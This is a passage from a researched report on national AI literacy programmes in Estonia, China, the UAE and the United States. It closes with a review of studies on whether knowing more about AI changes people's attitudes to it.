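AI Leap does not reach the adult public, for whom Finland designed its course. The Estonian Human Development Report's *Smart use of artificial intelligence requires human intelligence* (2026) argues that Estonia must also raise public awareness of AI's opportunities and risks. In October 2026 the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and the government, began looking for a partner to build minu.eesti.ai, a training platform. According to Daily Baltic's *State Chancellery seeks partner for 10 million euro AI training platform* (2026), the platform has a budget of €10 million and should help at least 100,000 people take part in workshops and other training. That is about 7% of the population, well above Finland's target of 1%.

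The content is less ambitious. The partner has to produce 1,000 short lessons with practical guidance on specific AI skills, as videos, written descriptions or checklists. A checklist can teach someone to summarise a report with a chatbot, but it can hardly teach them to work out how many healthy women a cancer scan will flag. Workshops with trained instructors could cover topics in more depth if the organisers choose to.

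Like Elements of AI, the platform will depend on people choosing to sign up, so it may mostly attract those who already use AI at work. But the tender requires dashboards to monitor results and a way for users to track their skills. If the State Chancellery tests people before their first lesson and after their last, and also tests similar people who never signed up, it could find out how much people learn from the platform, which Finland's course left unclear.

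## Compulsory AI lessons in China and the United Arab Emirates

Finns choose whether to take Elements of AI, and Estonian schools chose whether to join AI Leap. China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) make AI lessons compulsory, so the lessons also reach children who would never have signed up for a course. Both governments use AI widely and see the lessons partly as a way to get ahead in it. Pupils in either country may learn a good deal about how AI works but little about how to object to it.

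### From a 2022 module to a 2030 goal

In 2017, China's State Council, or cabinet, proposed AI courses for primary and secondary schools, according to *AI core competencies evaluation for elementary and secondary school students* (2026). The education ministry has since worked out what pupils should learn.

China's information technology standards of 2022 include a module called "AI and Smart Society" for grades 7 to 9. *How Does China Define AI Literacy for Students?* (Ross, 2026) explains that pupils learn to recognise AI applications, understand the technology behind them, and consider ethics and safety. They also compare their results with and without AI, which may show them that they did not need it. Guidelines from 2025 cover primary through upper-secondary school and divide AI literacy into knowledge, skills, thinking and values. They suggest that pupils explain why they chose an AI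 tool and show how they revised what it produced.

In April 2026 the Chinese Ministry of Education and four other government bodies issued a wider plan, the *"AI + Education" Action Plan*. Under it, AI should become a full part of local curricula, with a set number of lessons for each stage of schooling. It should also become a full part of the qualifying exams for teachers. Universities and the Open University system should develop AI courses for adults. UNESCO's Recommendation likewise refers to "all members of society", though much of what China plans for adults is about getting or keeping a job.

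In *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*, an investigation for the news agency Reuters, Chen and Ning (2026) describe the government's goal as universal AI literacy among schoolchildren by 2030. The plan itself is less definite, calling for an AI education system for all stages of schooling and "a long-term mechanism for cultivating AI literacy among all people" by that year. China could have both in place on time even if pupils learned little from them, and the goal does not define what a literate pupil can do.

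### The framework of November 2026

The ministry filled part of this gap on 30 November 2026 with a literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. Tang and Liu (2026), in *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》*, a newspaper report on the framework, list its 12 indicators:

| Dimension | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Values | Putting people first; sustainable development |
| Knowledge | Basic principles of AI; AI and the development of society |
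| Skills | Defining and breaking down problems; interacting with AI and guiding it; checking and evaluating content; reflecting and improving |
| Thinking | Computational thinking; systems thinking; critical thinking; innovative thinking |

Each indicator has a separate description for each school stage. Primary pupils mostly try AI out and form a first idea of it. Lower-secondary pupils apply it and learn to use it responsibly. Upper-secondary pupils take on complex tasks, evaluate AI systematically, and look at its effects from several points of view.

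The official in charge of basic education said in an interview (Jiao, 2026, *教育部基础教育司负责人就《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》答记者问*) that pupils should protect their own privacy and respect other people's privacy, dignity and intellectual property. They should also check an AI system's answers instead of treating them as authoritative, and should not leave key judgements or final decisions to AI.

The ministry's notice to the provinces, which appears in full in Weiyan Jiaoyu's *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》* (2026), requires them to base their AI courses, teaching and staffing on the framework. They must also monitor AI literacy regularly and include it in their assessments of education quality and in each pupil's "comprehensive" evaluation, a record that goes beyond exam marks. Few other governments have asked for anything like this, and UNESCO's Recommendation contains no measure of AI literacy.

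The same official warned schools not to turn the requirements into new exam targets that add to pupils' workload. This will be hard to prevent because several regions, including Ningxia and Gansu, intend to test AI literacy in school admissions by 2027, Chen and Ning found. Once a mark affects which school a child gets into, parents will pay for coaching. Zhang (2026), in *人工智能素养框架发布 第一条为何强调“以人为本”*, reports a better method from Cai Ke, a professor at Minzu University of China. Schools would collect pupils' outlines, drafts and notes on their revisions, and teachers would question them about their work. That would reveal much more than a written test, but a teacher with 45 pupils can't question each of them about every essay.

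### Hours, money and two very different schools

In China, the number of AI lessons depends on where a child lives, and it differs even between Beijing and Shanghai, two of the country's richest cities. Beijing requires at least eight class hours of AI education a year, or about one lesson every five weeks, according to *Chinese schools embrace AI tools, with caveats* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua. Chen and Ning report at least 30 hours a year in every grade in Shanghai, or nearly one a week. Confirmation from Shanghai itself is hard to find, though Zhang and Wang (2026), in *怎样以评价提升学生人工智能素养*, confirm that the city put AI into its local curriculum in September 2024. If both figures are right and stay the same, a child in Shanghai will have about 360 hours of AI lessons over 12 years of school, while a child in Beijing may have only 96.

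The largest gap Chen and Ning found was between two schools. Beijing New Talent Academy charges $39,000 a year and has its own curriculum in AI, robotics and programming. Its pupils program humanoid robots to play football, and one 13-year-old has used AI to build more than 200 apps. At Funan County Qinqing High School in rural Anhui, most of the 4,000 pupils are children of migrant workers, and the school lacks qualified teachers. Pupils follow AI-generated lessons in core subjects on tablets. Those who get stuck receive questions from the system instead of the answer.

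Both schools use a lot of AI, but pupils in Beijing study it and build things with it, while pupils in Anhui mainly use it to learn other subjects. A government could not detect this difference by counting tablets. The headmaster in Anhui believes the system helped raise university admission rates from below 60% to 90%, a figure Reuters could not verify. If he is right, the system may have done more for these children than any course on AI would have. But it does not teach them how an AI tutor works or when it might be wrong, even though they depend on one more than most pupils do.

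Public spending is hard to establish. The procurement documents that Reuters reviewed show at least $31 million for AI classroom equipment, training and teaching platforms in the past year, or about 16 cents for each of China's almost 200 million pupils. Chen and Ning think the real total is far higher, because thousands of local governments have their own budgets.

Families add to the gap. About 170,000 pupils signed up for one national AI competition in 2026, and some parents hire private tutors to teach their children programming, according to Xinhua's *Chinese youth learning to think with AI* (2026). CNA's *China's AI talent race is starting younger* (2026) attributes such early starts to the high premium on AI talent in China.

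Schools can still teach AI well without spending much. Xinhua reported on a primary school in Shenyang where classes share a handful of tablets. When an image generator drew a character called Kitty as a cat instead of a person, an English teacher there used the mistake to show the class the limits of the software's ability to interpret language. A school without any tablets could do the same with a printed picture.

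*China wants every pupil AI-literate by 2030, a Reuters investigation finds* (Stan, 2026) also summarises research on AI use and learning that Chen and Ning looked at. In a study of nearly 27,000 teenagers, AI use was associated with an 18% rise in homework scores within six months but a 20% fall in monthly exam scores. In a survey of more than 320,000 pupils, those who used AI at least three times a week scored lower on memory, comprehension, analysis and creativity than those who used it less. Neither study shows that AI caused the lower scores, since pupils who are already struggling may turn to it more. The studies also measured pupils' use of AI rather than their understanding of it.

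### Is there an agreed Chinese definition?

The most disputed finding was that China has "little consensus on what AI literacy means" or on how to teach and measure it. Chen and Ning reached it after several weeks of visiting schools, speaking to over a dozen parents, experts and educators, and reading more than 100 research papers and procurement documents.

Education specialists who work with Ross objected strongly and sent him several Chinese frameworks that define or assess AI literacy. Ross accepted that the frameworks exist but replied that having several of them does not prove consensus.

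The documents show that national officials agree with one another, since the 2025 guidelines and the 2026 framework have the same four dimensions. Frameworks vary more below the national level. In July 2026, Shanghai published its own assessment framework, which has four different dimensions: awareness, thinking, application and innovation, and social responsibility. It also gives more space to technical work, with separate indicators for processing data, training and evaluating models, and adjusting models. Researchers are still proposing alternatives. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe pupils' AI literacy as a concept that keeps changing with the technology in *中小学生人工智能素养*, and add a "3×3" framework of their own.

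A framework is also poor evidence of what happens in classrooms, and Reuters' visits and interviews are more useful for that. "Implementation is all over the place," said Ted Mo Chen of the education technology company ClassIn, who had seen few schools integrate AI into the curriculum effectively. A dozen or so interviews can't represent a country of China's size, but the ministry official agreed with much of the finding, saying in the interview about the new framework that local AI education had unclear literacy goals, unclear requirements for each stage, and no firm basis for teaching.

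Official definitions therefore existed, as the specialists said, but they had not yet produced a common practice, as Reuters reported. The ministry dated its notice 17 November, one day after Reuters published, so it had almost certainly finished most of the framework by then. The provinces now have one national definition to work from, but each has to set up its own monitoring, so a good result in Gansu may not mean the same as a good result in Shanghai.

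### The Emirates: more AI lessons and less screen time

Government schools in the UAE have taught AI as a subject since 2025. The education ministry listed seven areas when it announced the subject: basic concepts, data and algorithms, using software, ethical awareness, real-world applications, designing projects, and "policies and community engagement". The youngest children learn through stories and play. Older ones study bias and how algorithms work, and the oldest practise writing prompts and working through realistic situations. Schools teach it within an existing computing subject, so the school day did not get longer.

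In September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved an AI curriculum for all schools (Paul, 2026, *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE*). The government plans to train 22,000 teachers and other educators (Abigael and Grassi, 2026, *More AI and less screen time*), a large number for a small country. The training is in using AI for teaching, assessment and lesson planning, so teachers will still need to learn how to explain AI to young children.

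*Why the UAE is rolling out an AI literacy curriculum* (Tes, 2026) reports that Sarah Al Amiri, the education minister, is introducing the curriculum while reducing screen use. The two aims can be pursued together. Al Amiri holds that AI cannot replace human interaction in learning (Christou, 2026, *Human interaction will remain vital to learning despite rapid rise of AI*). Abigael and Grassi report that children learn about AI through play, discussion and critical thinking because teachers want to avoid making them more reliant on devices. Without a screen, a six-year-old can sort pictures of animals by rules, find one that the rules misclassify, and discuss why.

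The Emirati approach also avoids a weakness of Estonia's AI Leap, in which students received a chatbot but few lessons about AI. It does not address how children use AI at home. Ben Jaafar (2026), in *The UAE wants to teach schoolchildren how to question AI*, warns that many will otherwise learn to use AI alone in their bedrooms. In November 2026 the government added a national guide for parents, which covers AI's influence on children's thinking, social lives and emotions (The National's *UAE unveils AI guide for parents to support responsible use*, 2026). Published tests of what Emirati pupils have learned about AI since 2025 are hard to find, so people outside the ministry cannot easily judge how well the subject works.

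### Data, ethics and critical thinking

On paper, both countries teach much of what UNESCO's members agreed on, including ethics. China's framework starts with values, including fairness, the environment and the interests of future generations, and ethical awareness is one of the seven areas of the UAE's curriculum.

Data are more prominent in the Emirati subject, which has an area for data and algorithms. None of China's 12 national indicators is named after data. Chinese pupils learn about privacy and security in data collection, but UNESCO's members also wanted people to understand "the value of data". A 14-year-old may learn not to type her address into a chatbot without learning why a company wants a record of her questions.

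*Critical thinking* is one of the 12 Chinese indicators, and the ministry wants pupils to judge whether AI's output is true, reasonable and suitable. The ministry's official says they should rely on what they have learned, on facts and on "value criteria". Ross notes that all the documents he examined explicitly promote nearly the same socialist values, including harmony and patriotism. Under the April 2026 plan, the state will also develop AI models for "ideological and political education" and strengthen the "value alignment" of models for schools. A pupil can safely point out that a chatbot has the wrong date for a battle, but if a state-approved model repeats the official account of a sensitive event, the facts may conflict with the approved values, and her teacher can hardly encourage her to follow the facts.

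### AI literacy as talent policy

The Chinese ministry is open about its economic motive. Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026) reports an official's view that the framework is strategically important for developing innovative talent and making China a leading country in education, science and technology. The April plan covers "AI Talent Cultivation" and "AI Literacy Improvement" in the same chapter. Chen and Ning cite rivalry with the United States as another motive, since China's leaders hope that children who start early will later make major breakthroughs. The UAE wants to be among the world's leading AI countries by 2031.

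Teaching AI to find future engineers can also help AI literacy. Finance ministries fund what they expect to bring growth, and the lessons still teach students who won't become engineers. The search for talent also explains why China and the United Arab Emirates moved from policy to lessons faster than most of UNESCO's members.

Even the headmaster of the Beijing academy expects only a small minority of his pupils to become AI scientists or engineers. The others will mostly use AI or be assessed with it by an employer, a bank or a government office. Under a policy aimed at talent, the boy with 200 apps counts as a success, but the shop assistant who has learned that she can ask why software rejected her loan application does not. UNESCO's readiness assessment also favours talent.

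### Room to refuse AI, or to question the state's use of it

The central idea of the Chinese framework is human leadership when people and machines work together, which presupposes that they will. Cai told Tang and Liu that banning AI would only push pupils to use it in secret. In his reading, the framework replaces the question of whether pupils may use AI with how far they should use it, who judges, and how they record what they did. This approach is realistic, since a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 pupils found that over 60% had already used AI. The framework also gives pupils a good reason to do parts of a task themselves.

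The lessons leave less room for refusing AI altogether. The ministry's official hopes that pupils will give up both the belief that technology can do everything and the "fear of technology", so a teacher could easily treat a principled objection as fear. An example in Shanghai's assessment framework, in which primary pupils write a text to promote a reading festival, also favours using AI. At the lowest level, pupils use AI for an outline and write the first draft themselves. At the highest, they have AI improve their text and then check its changes for mistakes. A pupil who wrote an excellent text alone would have no obvious place on this scale. The OECD and Commission framework, by contrast, explicitly accepts refusal as a responsible choice.

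Questioning the state's own systems is even harder, and pupils in China encounter these systems at school. According to provincial plans that Reuters reviewed, Guizhou is bringing face recognition and behaviour analysis into classrooms, and Yunnan intends to use AI to record and analyse lessons in 14,000 classrooms. The national plan promotes digital student records and profiles, AI grading and AI exam monitoring. UNESCO's Recommendation, which China joined in adopting, calls for strict requirements on systems that monitor pupils or predict their behaviour.

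A pupil could use the framework's principles to challenge such a system. According to Zhang, the framework requires people to make the final decision on key matters and take responsibility for it. If a camera in Guizhou records her as inattentive, she could ask who checks the record and how often the camera is wrong. She could cite as a precedent China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which lets people refuse certain important decisions made only by automated means. Teaching that right would be a good lesson in informed refusal, but none of the 12 indicators is about contesting a decision, and the official's examples of responsible use are all duties for the pupil.

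In the UAE, the cabinet approved the new curriculum together with plans to make AI more prominent across government. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, promised that agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, would bring a "step change in government". The "Policies and community engagement" part of the curriculum would be the natural place to discuss which of these tasks officials should keep doing themselves.

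The OECD and Commission framework is not much better at this in the classroom. The difference is in what people can do after they leave school. Dutch campaigners took their government to court over SyRI and won. People in China and the UAE can't vote their national government out and can go to prison for criticising it, so a young person there who understands an AI system and objects to it may sensibly keep quiet.

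## The United States: a presidential order and company-backed training

States and local school districts decide what American schools teach, and federal law bars the US government from dictating it. The government therefore can't put AI on every school's timetable, as the Chinese and Emirati governments can. President Trump's executive order of April 2025 on AI education instead tries to influence schools through grants, a contest and partnerships with companies. Companies that sell AI have paid for much of the AI training American teachers have received since then.

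### What the order requires

An executive order instructs federal agencies but doesn't bind schools. This one, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (Federal Register, 2025), makes it US policy to promote "AI literacy and proficiency", and defines AI but not AI literacy. It has four main parts:

- A *task force* coordinates federal work on AI education. The head of the White House science office chairs it, and its members include the secretaries of education, labor, energy and agriculture.
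- In a *Presidential AI Challenge*, students and teachers compete by age group and region. The task force had 90 days to plan it, and agencies had another 12 months to hold it.
- *Grant priorities* direct existing federal money towards AI, for example in teacher training, apprenticeships and courses for high school students.
- *Partnerships* with AI companies, universities and non-profit groups should produce free-standing online materials on AI literacy and critical thinking. These had to be ready for classrooms within 180 days of the task force announcing its first partners, but the order set no date for that announcement.

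The order lists four purposes for the teacher training grants. Two are about teaching AI, either in computer science or across all subjects. The other two, cutting administrative work and improving "teacher training and evaluation", involve using AI as a tool. A district might read the last one as encouragement to use software to assess its teachers.

The order and UNESCO's Recommendation both support AI literacy, but for different reasons:

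| | UNESCO's Recommendation (2021) | US executive order (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who should learn | "All members of society" | Mainly school pupils and their teachers, but also adults who need new skills for work |
| Main purpose | Informed decisions about using AI, and protection from undue influence | An "AI-ready workforce" and the next generation of American AI innovators |
| Critical thinking | Included | Included |
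| Data, privacy and human rights | Included | Not mentioned |
| Deadlines | None | Mostly 90 to 120 days, for steps by agencies |

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025) gives the order's aim as maintaining America's "global dominance" in AI. That aim is closer to those of the Chinese and Emirati programmes than to that of the Recommendation, but both countries' programmes include ethics and the order doesn't. The order also doesn't mention that someone might sensibly decline to use AI. It leaves open the content of materials written under it, so they could still cover both topics.

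The order sets deadlines, which makes it firmer than the Recommendation, but they cover agencies' actions rather than pupils' learning. It calls for numerical goals only in its section on jobs, which requires the labor secretary to set targets for apprenticeships and for young people's participation in AI training.

### Federal money, Congress and the states

The order contains no new money, so agencies have to fund the work from existing programmes or use what companies offer. The total federal spending that followed is hard to find, partly because the budget still lists a teacher training grant that favours AI as a teacher training grant. The Department of Labor later produced an AI literacy framework, one of the four in which Lund and Teel found no substantive treatment of taking part in governance.

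*In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation's Classrooms?* (Buyinza, 2026) reported in June 2026 that no federal law or regulation covered the use of AI in classrooms. A federal law requires companies to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13, but it is more than two decades older than generative AI and doesn't address how companies train their models, as *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) explains. A broader bill on children's online safety passed the Senate in 2024 but has stalled since its reintroduction in 2025.

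The states have done more. By August 2026, 37 of them had published guidance on AI for schools, according to the Associated Press report *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (Gecker and Bynum, 2026). In 2024, Utah became the first state with a full-time official for AI in schools, Matt Winters. In the year to August 2026, he led training for over 7,000 teachers, almost a third of the state's public school teachers. The training starts with how AI works, including bias, false answers and privacy, before moving on to particular tools. Utah law requires every district to have an AI policy by July 2027. Winters also negotiated privacy terms and lower prices for the whole state, which a small rural district could hardly have done alone.

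Some cities have tightened their rules on AI in schools. In September 2026, New York City, which has the country's largest school system, imposed a one-year ban on pupils' use of AI tools in elementary schools, middle schools and most high schools. Schools can still teach AI literacy without these tools. Children can learn how a model goes wrong by sorting paper pictures, for example. But some schools may take the ban to mean that they should stop teaching about AI too.

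### A world map that makes teachers laugh

Gecker and Bynum report that Charleston County, a South Carolina district with 50,000 students, had no state guidance to follow as it prepared for the new school year. It hired AI for Education, an organisation that trains schools, and held focus groups, where it learned that students were using AI everywhere and nobody was guiding them.

At a training day for teachers and principals, the instructor asked an AI tool to make a map of the world. The map labeled Mali "Mail", Egypt "Sopth", and Libya "Africa". She recommended the demonstration to anyone who wants children not to trust these tools too much.

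The lesson is memorable and needs only one computer, but it works because the audience already knows where Egypt is. A made-up study in a chatbot's answer about the French Revolution looks just like a real one, and a pupil who has learned to expect comical errors may not look for plausible ones. Charleston's course for middle and high school students does cover plausible errors. It works through a request for help with a research paper, shows that a chatbot may invent studies and present them with complete confidence, and tells students to verify every fact. It also warns them that companies may store their conversations or use them for training.

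Lessons built on flaws also become outdated quickly. Image generators are improving fast, so a teacher who tries the demonstration next year may get a perfect map, and her class could conclude that the problem has gone away. She could instead have pupils predict which of ten questions the tool will get right, then check all ten answers against an atlas. Whatever the score, they would learn that they can't tell whether an answer is correct from how it looks.

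Neither version would teach pupils about AI that makes decisions about them, and the course as reported is mostly about chatbots. But the course fits a broader idea of literacy than prompt-writing. Rebecca Winthrop of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Gecker and Bynum that good AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it".

### What companies promised

The White House asked companies to pay for much of the work, and more than 100 had signed up by October 2025, according to Fortune's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025). Signatories of its "Pledge to America's Youth" include Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Snap and the games company Roblox.

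The largest pledges include the companies' own products. Microsoft announced a $4 billion initiative that covers training, research and gifts of its AI tools to teachers and students. All school districts and community colleges in Washington, Microsoft's home state, would get its Copilot tools free. Google promised $1 billion for AI education and job training, including free access to a version of its Gemini system for American high schools. Neither total shows how much will be spent on teaching people about AI. A free licence costs the company far less than its list price and may win it a long-term customer.

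The best-known project is the National Academy for AI Instruction, which the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union, launched in July 2025 with its New York City branch, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Over five years, Microsoft is to give $12.5 million and OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical help, while Anthropic has offered $500,000. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers by 2030, about one in ten nationwide. The contributions total $23 million, or less than $60 per teacher.

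It is hard to find a count of the teachers trained so far, or a published evaluation of what they learn. Journalists reported about 50 people at an AFT workshop in San Antonio in September 2025, and about 50 at an academy session in New York in March 2026. With groups of that size, the academy would need 8,000 sessions to reach its target, or more than four a day for five years. Most of its teaching will therefore have to be online, and a short online course is unlikely to change much about how someone teaches.

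The largest union, the National Education Association, has a smaller arrangement. Microsoft gave it $325,000 to develop short online courses, with a goal of training at least 10,000 members in the 2025/26 school year.

### Who controls the content

On paper, the unions control the training. Both required that educators, not funders, design and lead it, that it include several companies' tools, and that the union own the materials. John Holleran, who teaches at the academy, told Buyinza's audience of education journalists that the companies do not help develop its courses, though their representatives sometimes visit to collect feedback and answer questions. The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, also said that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the curriculum (*Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*, Sparks, 2026).

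These assurances come from the union, which has reasons to defend the deal, but nothing in the reporting contradicts them. In sessions that journalists attended, teachers in San Antonio generated lesson plans with five AI tools, and one left with a plan to make illustrated flashcards in English and Spanish. Teachers in New York built AI agents, for example to write letters to parents. Sparks (2026), in *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses*, reports experts' warning that a teacher who has AI write such letters may become less likely to remember important details about her students.

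This is useful professional training, and some of it covers safety and privacy. But it mostly teaches people to use AI tools, and it wouldn't prepare a teacher to explain to a class why a hiring model rejects good applicants. Two sessions can't represent the whole academy, and its online courses may differ.

### The case against the money, and the union's reply

The teachers Emily Cherkin and Denise Champney argue against the academy in *An Uncomfortable Union*, an essay in the newsletter firstfish. They compare the funding to a tobacco company paying for courses on nicotine addiction, and argue that the companies want to replace the teachers the union represents. They also recall that the AFT took almost $11 million from the Gates Foundation between 2009 and 2014, then broke with it after members objected to the foundation's influence on how schools evaluated teachers.

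Their claim that the companies aim to replace teachers is stronger than their evidence, which is mainly a private school chain that uses AI tutors. Their worry about conflict of interest doesn't depend on that claim, because a company that sells AI gains when teachers become comfortable with AI, even if it has no say in the courses. Including several companies' tools prevents the academy from favouring Microsoft over Google, but it doesn't address this conflict, since all the companies benefit if teachers learn to choose between chatbots without considering whether to use one at all.

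The funders have since launched products for the same teachers. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teachers in November 2025, and Anthropic announced Claude for Teachers in July 2026, as Education Week (2026) reported. Anthropic's product page, *Claude for Teachers*, mentions the company's work with the AFT on privacy standards. A teacher may reasonably infer from this that her union approves of the product, and that impression is commercially valuable to the company.

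Weingarten's main reason for taking the money is that schools lack funds. "There is no one else who is helping us with this," she told the Associated Press, adding that the union had approached the companies. In an email to members on the day of the launch, the AFT also cited the Trump administration's hostility to public education. Teachers do need help. In a Gallup survey published in May 2026, nearly 70% said they had received no guidance on using AI for one-to-one teaching.

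Utah found another source of money, at least on a small scale. A local healthcare provider, which doesn't sell a chatbot, gave $500,000, as much as Anthropic offered the academy. The money paid for an eight-person team to hold over 150 AI literacy sessions around the state. But few states could train every teacher this way, and the obvious funder for a national programme is the federal government, which has mostly asked companies to contribute.

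The union's actions since 2025 are better evidence of its independence than its promises are. In May 2026, Weingarten called for a ban on AI tools for elementary school pupils, a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16, and a tax on large technology companies. She also wanted the federal government to develop teacher training that is independent of AI developers. The union's delegates adopted the plan in July. The union would be unlikely to propose taxing its funders if they controlled it, but by calling for independent training it concedes that company funding is second best.

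### From training to contracts

The union also used its relationship with the companies to negotiate over their products. In September 2026, Microsoft agreed to a 30-page privacy and safety standard for schools. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) lists its terms. Microsoft may not train its models on student data, sell the data or offer companion chatbots to students. It must report breaches within 72 hours and give families plain-language guides to how its AI tools work. Districts can write these terms into their contracts, then cancel or seek damages if Microsoft breaks them.

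The guides may matter as much as the bans for AI literacy. The comparison with medical consent implied that general education can't replace an explanation of the particular system, and here a contract requires a company to provide that explanation.

The standard still lets Microsoft "improve products" with data about how students use its tools once it has removed their names, but researchers have shown that AI models can often identify people from such records. Microsoft made the agreement with the academy, which gets more than half of its pledged funding from Microsoft, so districts will have to enforce the standard. Josh Golin, who heads the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Common Dreams that this unfairly burdens schools and that legislators should have set rules for the whole industry.

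Anthropic signed a binding agreement with the union on 9 November, which AFT (2026) says makes its standards enforceable in thousands of schools. OpenAI was still negotiating in September. Even careful teachers need clear terms. Anthropic had presented Claude for Teachers as aligned with federal law on student records, but in August it had to clarify that teachers who upload students' work without their district's approval might break that law.

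### Leaving UNESCO

The United States wasn't a member of UNESCO when the Recommendation passed in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, but on 22 July 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would leave again on 31 December 2026. The State Department accused UNESCO of advancing "divisive social and cultural causes" and said that membership was not in the national interest (Michigan Public, 2025), stated reasons that were unrelated to AI education.

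The U.S. withdrawal will cost UNESCO about 8% of its budget. UNESCO expected such a cut and diversified its sources of funding after Trump's first withdrawal, in 2017, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). The loss will still make its education work more dependent on donors who choose which projects to fund.

Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* stresses the loss of an American voice in talks on global education. The United States, where most leading AI companies are based, will have no vote on whatever follows UNESCO's 2026 consultation on education and AI, though it could attend as an observer, as it did in 2021. American companies can still work with UNESCO directly, so they may have more influence there than their government.

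Very little will change in American classrooms in January. UNESCO's frameworks never bound any school, and anyone can still download them. American teachers can also use the OECD and European Commission framework, which the American non-profit CodeAI helped to write. The US government will no longer have to report to UNESCO on how it applies the Recommendation. Those reports were one of the few occasions on which it would have had to explain what it teaches the general public, rather than workers, about AI.

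## Experiments and surveys on what AI literacy changes

The American, Estonian and Chinese programmes all assume that people who know more about AI make better choices about it. Researchers have begun to test this, mostly in small, short studies, many of which measure how much people think they know. The results so far suggest that a little teaching can easily make people warier of AI. Teaching them to tell when AI is wrong is harder, though one recent workshop had some success.

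### The deficit model

Governments once had a similar hope for teaching science. The "deficit model", as critics call it, holds that people oppose technologies such as genetically modified crops because they lack knowledge, and that teaching them the facts will win their support.

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more scientific facts tended to view science more favourably, but the correlation was only about 0.08 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one), so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the differences in attitudes. The link also varied between fields of science. In Britain, Evans and Durant (1995) found that better-informed people were more favourable to science in general but less supportive of morally contentious research, such as work on human embryos.

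A government that teaches people about AI to make them accept it will therefore probably be disappointed. The teaching may still have worked, because two people can understand face recognition equally well and disagree about it if one cares more about privacy.

### People who know less are keener on AI

People who know less about AI may be more receptive to it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) first asked four groups to guess whether people who know more about AI want to use it more. Between 64% and 74% of each group said yes. All 36 senior managers they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

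The researchers then ran seven studies and mostly found the opposite. Participants in all but the first took a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions. The correlations below are calculated from the published statistics for the first six studies. A negative correlation means that people who knew less were keener.

| Study | Participants | Measure of keenness on AI | Correlation with AI literacy |
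|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with favourable statements about AI | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 people online | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool over six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 people, representative of the US | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 people online | Agreement with favourable statements about AI | −0.07 |
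| 6 | 1,099 people online | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The first result, though large, is the least informative because the researchers measured a country's AI literacy by such things as AI jobs and online courses. The link also weakened when they controlled for each country's level of development. In Study 4, people who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly were, on average, one point closer to preferring a human on a seven-point scale. In Study 5, the link was about as weak as the one for science in general.

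Tully and colleagues think that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who assumes that a chatbot needs feelings to write a moving love poem may be awestruck and want to use it, while someone who knows that the model learned patterns from a vast amount of text will be less amazed. In Studies 4 and 5, people with lower AI literacy scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In Study 5, they did so even though they rated AI as less capable than high scorers did and feared it more.

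Study 7 is the best support for this explanation. Half of the 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. The other half considered related tasks that don't, such as checking the outlet's sources. People with lower scores were keener on AI for the first kind of task, while people with higher scores were keener on it for the second. High scorers therefore seem more selective about AI than generally averse to it, although the researchers did not check whether AI was better at the tasks that high scorers would give it.

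Seeing AI as magical is probably only part of the explanation, since in Study 4 it accounted for between a tenth and a third of the link between knowing less about AI and being keener on it. None of the seven studies taught anyone about AI, so they can't show that learning about it makes people less keen. People who already dislike AI may read more about its failures and so come to know more about it.

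Other researchers have questioned how general the finding is. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) reanalysed Study 3 and concluded that people with lower scores were mainly more likely to have tried several of the less common tools. They did not necessarily use those tools more often, and the data don't show that they were more open to AI in general. Careless answers could produce the same pattern. Average use in Study 3 was below 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("on a weekly basis"), so a participant who clicked at random would have failed the literacy test and looked like a heavy user of all the tools. The survey began with an attention check, but only four people failed it.

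*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), a survey of 139 students, found that those who specialised in AI were more willing to adopt it, but also more aware of its risks when these were stated explicitly. This contradicts Tully and colleagues less than it seems to, because people who like AI are more likely to choose to study it.

Stated intentions are also a poor guide to what people do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate of use was 47%. For the easy versions of the tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, the figures were 20% and 38%. Six of Tully and colleagues' seven studies rely on stated preferences or opinions.

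Some evidence suggests that teaching can make people less willing to use AI for risky purposes without affecting their willingness to use it for safer ones. In an experiment with 599 people, those who had a short lesson on ChatGPT were less inclined than a control group to ask it risky health questions (2.4 or 2.7 on a five-point scale, depending on the lesson, compared with 3.1). Their intention to ask it low-risk questions did not change. This is the effect one would hope for from AI literacy, but the experiment measured intentions, not behaviour.

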